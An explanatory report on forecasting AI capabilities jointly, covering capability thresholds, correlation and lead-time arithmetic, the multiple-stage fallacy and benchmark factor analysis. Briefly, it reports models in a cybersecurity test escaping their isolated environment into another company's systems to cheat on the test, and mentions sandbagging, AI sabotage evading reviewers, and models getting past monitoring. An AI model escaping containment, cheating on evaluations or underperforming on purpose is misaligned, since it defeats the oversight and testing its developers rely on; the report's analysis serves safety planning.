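# Forecasting AI Capabilities Jointly: How Transformative, Dangerous and Safety-Relevant Capabilities Depend on One Another

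## What does it mean for one AI capability to depend on another?

AI capability forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things, and how likely that is by a given date. Forecasters usually estimate each ability separately, with one date for AI that can do AI research, another for AI that can run a cyberattack by itself, and another for AI that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Joint forecasting estimates several abilities together, because they may share causes or depend on one another. The choice of method matters most for predicting which abilities will come first, such as whether AI that can catch flaws in the work of other AI systems will arrive before AI that can do serious damage.

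The claim that one AI capability depends on another can be statistical or causal. The statistical claim is that news about one capability should change what a forecaster expects of the other. The causal claim is that changing one capability would change the other. Statistical evidence is much easier to get, but most decisions about safety depend on whether the causal claim is true.

### Capability and propensity

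A capability is what an AI system can do when someone prompts it properly, gives it the right tools and gets it to try. Capabilities come in degrees, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) ties them to the specific conditions under which the system works. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The Safety Report's glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with what people intend.

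More capability helps a system succeed, but a propensity, such as risk-taking, can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a statistical model in which the chance of success on a task rises with capability along an S-shaped curve, but rises and then falls as a propensity gets stronger. In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth $15 on average, against $10 for the safe option and $5 for the long shot, so an overcautious system that takes the $10 and a reckless one that tries for the $500 both do worse on average. When the researchers raised and lowered the propensities of models from six families, capability and propensity together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone.

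Harm can also require both a dangerous capability and misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the incident as a combination of the two in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026). OpenAI could have learned from a good forecast of cyber skill that its models were capable of this, but not that they would do it.

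### One skill in three groups

People who study AI risk sort capabilities by their consequences. A transformative capability, such as automating AI research, could greatly change the economy or the pace of research. A dangerous capability could enable severe harm, through misuse or the system's own actions. A safety-relevant capability helps people prevent harm, for instance by finding flaws in another system's work.

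The groups overlap, and finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) belongs to all of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an Anthropic model the source code of real programs and asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported what it found, with a demonstration. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that focuses on security.

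A developer who receives such a report can fix the flaw, so the skill is safety-relevant. An attacker can write an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw, so the skill is also dangerous. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The case for calling the skill transformative is a bit weaker and rests mostly on cost. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which is cheap for specialist work. Finding faults in code is also a good part of a research engineer's work, so a model that excels at it is probably some way towards automating AI research.

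Whether the skill does harm depends a lot on who has it. Anthropic gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, hoping they would fix the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Musheno's test for a dangerous capability also depends on the user as well as the model. Under this test, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm, and a state laboratory faces different constraints from a novice with a laptop.

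### How developers measure capabilities and set thresholds

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, which lets people compare systems. A benchmark becomes less useful once systems score near the top. Mythos Preview did so on most of Anthropic's security benchmarks, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues moved on to real software. Agent tasks are closer to a job, because evaluators give a system tools and a goal and leave it to work through many steps. A human uplift study measures people instead, comparing a group that has the AI with a group that has, say, only the internet. In one such study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether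 people completed the multi-stage work. Newer models may do better, but in these studies "help with virology" behaved like at least two capabilities, help with writing a protocol and help with laboratory work, so forecasters should be wary of treating it as one.

All these methods observe performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes performance from competence, which means having a capability whether or not a test shows it. A low score can mean that the system lacks the skill, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the system deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

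Developers use capability thresholds to turn such measurements into decisions. A threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. At High, the company requires safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it also requires them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) organizes its thresholds differently.

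| Area | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without people | One threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons; another for replacing the rare experts who could design new ones |
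| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No separate threshold in the main table |
| AI research | Worth a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automated research, for which one sign is a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |

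A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's models were approaching the High level in biology in June 2025, and that the company could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. The thresholds can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

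### Five kinds of link

Thresholds for separate areas invite forecasts for separate areas, one date per line. But at least five mechanisms can tie two capabilities together:

- They can have a common cause. More computing power and more data can improve a model's chemistry and its programming in the same training run, even if neither skill helps the other.
- Training on one kind of task can improve performance on another, which researchers call transfer. Practice in writing ordinary software might make a model better at breaking it.
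- One capability can be a prerequisite of the other. A system that works alone has to find a flaw before it can exploit it.
- Two capabilities can be complementary in use, so that one is worth more when the other is present. Skill at hacking does more damage in a system that can also work for days without supervision.
- There can be feedback, where one capability speeds up the development of the other. AI that automates AI research could bring forward whatever the research is aimed at.

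Real cases mix these. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This may well be transfer, but the evidence is a developer's explanation of a single model, with no comparison against an otherwise identical model that had less training in code. A bigger training run that improved every capability at once would look much the same from outside.

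The prerequisite link is clearer in the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It turned the flaws it had found in part of Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team re-ran the experiment. So models can learn to find flaws some time before they become much use for attacks. However, an attacker doesn't need the model to find a flaw if they can give it one that someone else has published.

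Both companies' frameworks contain links of this sort, despite the separate rows. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone over long periods might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. This is complementarity, which affects how bad the harm is once both capabilities exist but need not make them arrive at the same time. Anthropic describes feedback, in which automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Anyone who accepts this can't sensibly forecast when models will reach the biological thresholds without also considering when they will reach the research threshold.

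Unrelated skills will improve together if a developer decides to train for both. CSIS points out that training favours skills that are easy to check, above all coding, so some of the apparent link between capabilities may reflect what was convenient to train. Developers' priorities are another common cause, but a less stable one than the supply of chips, which changes much more slowly.

### What a correlation leaves open

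Suppose that across thirty models, the ones that are good at writing exploits are also good at reviewing AI-written code for sabotage. As long as developers keep building models in roughly the same way, a new model's high score on writing exploits is a reason to expect a high score on review. Someone who only wants to predict the review score hardly needs to know why the two abilities go together.

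Now suppose that a developer removes exploit-writing from the training data, hoping to get a model that can review code but not attack it. The result depends on why the two skills rose together in the original thirty models, and the correlation is the same under each of three explanations. If both skills rose only because training runs were getting bigger, review should be unaffected, because it never relied on the exploits. If practice with exploits was teaching the models to recognize sabotage, review will get worse. If the exploit skill came from ordinary programming, the filter may achieve very little, because the models will still learn the skill from that.

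The effects of other interventions also depend on why the two skills are correlated. If computing power drives both, capping it would slow both, which would hurt defenders as well as attackers. If a company's training choices created the correlation, the company could break it by no longer paying for one kind of training. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers need something closer to an experiment, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient and see what else changes.

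A separate forecast is a probability distribution for one capability, with no information about the others. For example, one forecast might give an even chance that AI can reliably detect sabotage in code by the end of 2028, and another might give an even chance that AI can carry out sabotage that human reviewers miss by the same date. These forecasts don't show how likely the two capabilities are to occur together, which someone deciding how much to rely on AI reviewers needs to know. A joint forecast is one probability distribution over both capabilities. It assigns a probability to each combination, including the one where AI can carry out such sabotage but can't reliably detect it. Forecasters can also build a joint forecast from conditional estimates of how likely the detection capability is if the sabotage capability arrives and if it doesn't.

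A joint forecast based on past correlations, even a good one, applies only if developers carry on much as before. To predict the effect of a compute cap or a data filter, a forecaster also has to take a position on what causes those correlations.

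## What goes wrong when capabilities are forecast separately?

A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to AI sabotage and a 50% chance to AI that detects it, as in the earlier example, might be perfectly calibrated, meaning that half of everything they call 50% likely comes true. But those two forecasts are consistent with any probability from 0% to 50% for the combination people worry about, sabotage without detection. The probability is 25% if the two capabilities are independent, 0% if they always arrive together, and 50% if each arrives only when the other doesn't. Better evidence about either capability alone won't settle which of these is closest.

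### Needing every skill, or any one of them

An attack might require an AI system to have three skills: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, and working unattended for days. If each skill has a 30% chance of arriving by a given date and the three are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they are fully dependent, so that either all three arrive by that date or none do, the chance is 30%, about eleven times as high.

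Suppose instead that each of three capabilities would be enough for serious harm on its own, and that each has a 30% chance of arriving. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, if they are independent, and 30% if they are fully dependent. Dependence therefore lowers the chance that at least one arrives, even though it raises the chance that all three do.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, there might be a one-in-four chance that AI progress is fast. Each skill has a 90% chance of arriving if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each skill still has a 30% chance overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), so the separate forecasts are the same as before. A forecaster can get the joint probabilities by multiplying the skills' chances within each world, fast and slow, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each world is.

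| Link between the three skills | All three arrive | At least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 66% |
| Shared driver (fast or slow progress) | 18% | 45% |
| Fully dependent | 30% | 30% |

The expected number of skills is 0.9 in every row. A forecaster who assumes nothing about how the skills are linked can say only that the chance of all three is between 0% and 30%, and that the chance of at least one is between 30% and 90%. The chance of at least one is 90% if no two of the skills arrive together.

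When capabilities share causes, a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that AI acquires all the skills an attack requires, and overestimate the chance that at least one of several dangers arises. It's therefore hard to correct for the mistake by being more cautious in general.

Forecasters in other fields have also made the mistake of treating related outcomes as independent. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016), financial institutions misjudged the probability of mass defaults on risky mortgages before the financial crisis of 2007 because they failed to see that the defaults were correlated. Polling errors were correlated too in the 2016 US presidential election, when almost all the polls in swing states put Hillary Clinton two to six points too high. Averaging many polls removes errors that have separate causes, but it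 can't remove an error that the polls share. According to Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math*, Reuters ignored the possibility of a shared error and gave Clinton a 90% chance of winning, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight allowed for it and gave her about 70%. Clinton's defeat doesn't show that 70% was right, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten, but forecasters already had reason to allow for shared errors before the election.

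Quanta Magazine also describes an imaginary state where Clinton leads by 3.5 points and one model gives her a 99% chance. If every poll is four points too favourable to her, the right figure is 37%. A better forecaster would not have gone that low in advance, because nobody knew the size or direction of the error. But the example shows how wrong a confident forecast can be when it assumes that errors are independent. For AI capabilities, the equivalent of a shared polling error is a wrong view of how fast the whole field is moving, which would push every date on a forecaster's list in the same direction.

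### Which capability comes first

Many plans for safe AI rely on AI becoming good enough at helping people check the work of other AI systems (oversight assistance) before some dangerous capability arrives. If oversight assistance becomes good enough on date O and the dangerous capability arrives on date D, the lead time is L = D − O, which is negative if oversight comes later.

The average lead time depends only on the separate forecasts. If a forecaster expects oversight half a year before the dangerous capability, the average is half a year, however the two are linked. The spread around that average does depend on the link. For any two uncertain dates,

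Var(L) = Var(D) + Var(O) − 2 Cov(D, O)

where the variance (Var) is the square of the standard deviation and the covariance (Cov) measures how much the dates move together. If both dates have the same standard deviation, s, and the correlation between them is r, each variance is s² and the covariance is rs². So

Var(L) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

As r approaches 1, the variance of the lead time shrinks towards zero because the two dates share more of their uncertainty. With s = 2 years and r = 0.9, the dates behave as if a shared shift, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years, moved both of them, and a separate shift, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 years, moved each one independently. A chip shortage might be part of the shared shift. It delays both capabilities by the same amount, so it cancels out of the lead time and only the separate shifts are left.

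Getting probabilities out of this takes one more assumption, which is that the dates are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and so does the gap between them. If m is the average lead time, the chance that oversight comes first is then

P(L > 0) = Φ(m ÷ s√(2(1 − r)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. With m = 0.5 and s = 2, this gives Φ(0.18), or 57%, when r = 0, and Φ(0.56), or 71%, when r = 0.9. The table gives the rest of the picture, first with oversight expected half a year earlier and then with the dangerous capability expected half a year earlier.

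| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the lead time | 2.8 years | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |
| **Oversight expected first** | | | |
| Oversight comes first | 57% | 60% | 71% |
| Oversight leads by over a year | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| Dangerous capability leads by over a year | 30% | 23% | 5% |
| **Dangerous capability expected first** | | | |
| Dangerous capability comes first | 57% | 60% | 71% |
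| Dangerous capability leads by over a year | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| Dangerous capability leads by over two years | 30% | 23% | 5% |

If oversight is expected before the dangerous capability, a high correlation makes that order more likely, and the chance of going more than a year with the dangerous capability but without adequate oversight falls from 30% to 5%. But a high correlation also makes a long lead for oversight less likely. If a company needs a year to turn a promising technique into monitoring that works across its systems, its chance of having that year falls from 43% to 29%.

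With the two expected dates reversed, correlation raises the chance of the bad order from 57% to 71% but makes long gaps rarer. Whether that is better or worse overall depends on how the harm happens. If the first month with the dangerous capability is enough for a disaster, the order is nearly all that matters, and correlation hurts. If other safeguards could hold for a year but not for two, correlation helps a lot, because it cuts the chance of a gap longer than two years from 30% to 5%. If the two expected dates are the same, each capability has an even chance of coming first at any correlation below 1, and correlation affects only the length of the gap.

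Two forecasters could make the same forecast for each of two capabilities and still disagree about the order in which they will arrive. Both forecasters would get the same score on every question about a single capability, so a good record on such questions is of little use in deciding whose forecast of the order to trust.

The percentages in the table depend on the normality assumption, which is clearly wrong in places, although the formula for the variance of a difference holds for any pair of dates with finite variances. If a capability's expected date is three years away and the standard deviation is two years, a normal distribution puts about 7% of the probability in the past. Arrival dates can also be late by more than they can be early, and some capabilities may never arrive. A common fix is to assume that the logarithm of the waiting time is normal, which rules out past dates and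 allows for long delays. The same formula then gives the chance of each order, because taking logarithms doesn't change which waiting time is longer, but the gap becomes a ratio of waiting times instead of a number of years.

The effect of correlation depends on the assumption of equal standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is one year for oversight and three for the dangerous capability, with oversight still expected half a year earlier. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 then raises the chance that oversight comes first only from 56% to 59%. A shared delay moves the dangerous capability's date much further than oversight's, so much less of the delay cancels out when the two dates are compared. High correlation gives a reliable order only if the capabilities respond to common causes by similar amounts, and a correlation coefficient alone doesn't show whether they do.

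### The dispute over multiplying stages

People who estimate existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some similarly permanent disaster) have argued for years about how to multiply probabilities. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 as a product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages:

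- People can build AI systems that plan and that understand how to gain power: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This goes as far as permanently disempowering humanity: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

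The product is about 5%, a figure that Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's stages tends to produce small numbers whatever the truth. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near the middle, so an argument with n stages ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares also argues that futures in which the first few stages come true probably share some underlying cause, which should make the later stages much more likely.

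Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and their favourite example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied that his chance was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. This gap suggests that Silver hadn't asked what he would believe about Trump after four victories. It is more telling than Trump's later success, which, as Arbital concedes, doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate in 2015.

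The multiplication itself is fine. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and this is true however the events are linked. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, makes this point and locates the errors elsewhere: in failing to condition properly on the earlier stages, and in treating optional stages as necessary. The example of fast and slow progress shows how much conditioning can matter. The first skill has a 30% chance. Once it has arrived, the fast world is much more probable, so the second skill has a 70% chance, and after both have arrived the third has an 87% chance. The product is the 18% in the table. Someone who sees that the skills are linked, but raises the later figures only to 40% and 50%, will get 6%.

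Small failures of this kind compound over long lists. In the dialogue's example, someone splits a claim whose correct probability is 90% into two dozen stages. If a forecaster gives each stage 95%, which hardly sounds pessimistic, the product is about 29%. The stages would have to average about 99.6% each to give the correct answer, and few people are comfortable assigning probabilities that high.

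Forecasters who know about the problem can try to avoid it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to reach 0.4% for AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. When a commenter objected that cheap AI and a massive expansion of chip production were strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but said they had already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded when they gave the expansion of chip and power production a 46% chance. Their unconditional figure would have been much lower. This answers the objection in principle, but readers still have to judge whether 46% is high enough for a world that already has the algorithms and very cheap computing, and no rule about the number of stages can settle that.

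In a similar reply to Soares, Carlsmith says that some claims really do need many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He thinks a good argument should make a factor its own premise when it drives several stages. He accepted that he might have underrated the link between AI doing a trillion dollars of damage and AI disempowering humanity, but he doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon advanced AI arrives.

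A three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument also gave about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the charge that the number of stages produced the answer, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares's quick estimates were 77% with three stages and about 69% with six, so the number of stages made some difference, but much less than his disagreement with Carlsmith about AI did.

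A forecast can also depend on which outcome is treated as needing many conditions. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticizes Carlsmith for framing the matter as avoiding a catastrophe, when it could be framed as reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. In Soares's example, survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gives these chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith reasonably replies that people might survive without all three. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an outcome look likely by adding up slightly exaggerated probabilities for many routes to it. Shared causes make this worse because they make several routes more likely to be open together, and simply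 adding the probabilities counts those futures more than once.

The critics are right that forecasts of AI capabilities should use conditional probabilities, but they would be wrong to reject multiplying probabilities altogether. Assuming independence is especially hard to defend for skills that come out of the same training run, because they have a more obvious common cause than the difficulty of alignment and the date of advanced AI do.

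### When separate forecasts are enough

Many decisions depend on only one threshold. If OpenAI wants to know when its safeguards for the High level in cybersecurity must be ready, it needs only a forecast for that level of cyber skill. A joint distribution that includes biology would give the same dates, though news about biology might still be a reason to revise the cyber forecast.

Separate forecasts are also enough to calculate the expected value of a total. If each of three capabilities would cost a company $10 million in new safeguards, and each has a 30% chance of arriving this year, the expected cost is $9 million whether or not the capabilities depend on one another. But the chance of having to spend the full $30 million this year rises from 2.7% if they are independent to 30% if they are fully dependent. That difference matters to a company with one small safety team, which would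 have to work on all three sets of safeguards in the same year.

Sometimes the separate forecasts are so lopsided that the dependence between capabilities hardly matters. If one necessary skill has a 2% chance of arriving, the combination has at most a 2% chance. If oversight is expected six years before the dangerous capability, and each date has a standard deviation of two years, oversight has a 98% chance of coming first even when the dates are independent.

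A decision that seems to depend on one capability threshold can also depend on a second capability. If a company's safeguard for a dangerous cyber capability is an AI monitor, the company needs to know both when the dangerous capability will arrive and whether the monitor will be good enough by then.

The more practical objection to joint forecasts is that they require correlations nobody knows. Ten capabilities have 45 pairwise correlations, and a forecaster may have to guess most of them. But multiplying separate forecasts together assumes that every correlation is zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. The easiest response is to try a low correlation and a high one before building anything more elaborate. If a company would make the same choice whether the risk of a year without adequate oversight was 5% or 30%, it doesn't need to know the correlation.

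## Do AI capabilities rise together?

Nobody can measure the correlation between two capabilities' arrival dates before they arrive, so the closest evidence is how models score on existing tests. These scores show fairly clearly that a model that does well on one kind of task usually does well on most others. The reasons are much less clear, but one is that newer and bigger models are better at nearly everything.

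### Correlations between benchmarks

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed scores for only 29 models, many of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to summarizing news articles. The average correlation between pairs of tasks across the models was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

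Later estimates of the correlation between benchmarks are higher. Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's method note gives those two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough. On these figures, though, a coding test predicts a model's rank in maths surprisingly well, almost as well as another maths test does.

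Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, using 96 versions of recent models that had scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools, and these four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

The names of benchmarks are a poor guide to which ones correlate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often correlated no more strongly than a reasoning benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark did. In some cases the format of a test, such as multiple choice, mattered more than its subject. Tests of the same safety concept, by contrast, often correlated only weakly. Some safety tests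 measure propensities, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, so there's less reason to expect their scores to rise with capability. An exception is accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, which correlates more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Burnell and colleagues had also found that BBQ grouped with reasoning tasks three years earlier.

### From correlations to a general factor

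Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes a table of correlations with a few dimensions. It first rescales every benchmark to have a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component has positive weights on all the benchmarks and accounts for much of the variance, it is a general factor, and a model with a high value on it is good at most of the benchmarks.

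*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to maths and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

These percentages sound like a discovery on top of the correlations, but they are mostly the same information. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

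share = r + (1 − r) ÷ k

For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives the first component 81% of the variance. Its actual share was 79%. Using fewer benchmarks inflates the share slightly. At a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 70% with four benchmarks and 61% with 27.

In published studies, a single factor explains between a third and nine-tenths of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75%, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90%, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports 72%. Its sample of 4,395 models was by far the largest.

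| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | All variance, after rotation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | All variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Variance the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | All variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | All variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | All variance |
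| Zhu, with three factors | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | Variance the tests share |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Krakauer used five well-known tests of knowledge, maths and coding. Epoch's collection also includes tests of operating a computer, playing a factory-building game and understanding video. It has many gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates from similar models.

The rest comes largely from statistical choices. Kearns and Zhu used factor analysis, which separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, and a percentage of shared variance isn't comparable with a percentage of total variance. Burnell and colleagues also rotated their factors, redrawing the dimensions so that each lined up with one group of tasks. This divided the general part among three factors, for comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), which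 still correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. So their conclusion that capabilities "are not monolithic" doesn't really conflict with a general factor. Their factor model also fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with 27 tasks and only 29 models.

Even the number of factors can depend on how the scores are transformed. Kearns transformed them to allow for an S-shaped relation between capability and performance, and added model size as an explanatory variable. The dominant factor then split into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that it had been a proxy for size. But without the size variable, the transformed scores split almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the split. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the first factor larger.

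### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues used their components for forecasting, in what they call observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to the computing power that went into training, within one family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. Observational scaling laws put a short list of capability scores, S, between the two:

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

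log-odds of success on a complex task ≈ β · S + α

Here C is the training compute. The values of θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, but β and α are the same for every family. This lets a forecaster pool models from many developers, including those whose training compute is secret, since S comes from benchmark scores.

Within model families, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. Programming skill was especially important for these tasks, so a forecaster using only the general component would have missed useful information.

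This is good evidence that cheap tests can help predict capabilities that are expensive to test. But these predictions depend on β staying the same for future models, and developers might change β by training models directly on agent tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number, even though few models have taken all the same tests. Its statistical framework comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

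score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how many extra points of capability it takes to go from a poor score to a good one. The computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from nothing but the scores. It has no information about release dates or compute.

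The units of the capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In its example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
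|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Which of these two capabilities comes first depends on the score the forecaster chooses as the threshold. Models should reach 30% on WeirdML before 30% on ARC-AGI, but 70% on ARC-AGI before 70% on WeirdML. Apart from uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, the ECI formula fixes the order at each threshold, so faster progress brings both dates forward without swapping them. A forecaster who predicts several capabilities from the ECI alone is therefore assuming an extreme form of dependence among them.

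We can test whether capabilities rise together by checking how well the index's formula fits the benchmark scores. The index itself can't show this, because the formula assumes it. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. That's a good fit for one number per model, but other dimensions of capability could explain some of the remaining variation.

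### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues write that they chose a single number for simplicity and that it "of course" can't fully capture what models can do. The index's errors varied by developer. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

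Zhu tested whether these smaller differences are useful for prediction by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work, the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. Three factors accounted for 81%, a small but probably real gain, and they also helped on most of the other benchmarks. The advantage appeared with simple linear methods but not with methods based on decision trees, though those were less accurate. Zhu also ran the standard test for the number of factors on the same data, and it found only one. With 96 models, that test detects a second factor only if it is fairly large, so the result doesn't establish that there is only one capability.

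Some tests hardly follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a visual puzzle test adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but a general factor describes only the tests included in the analysis and may not extend to others.

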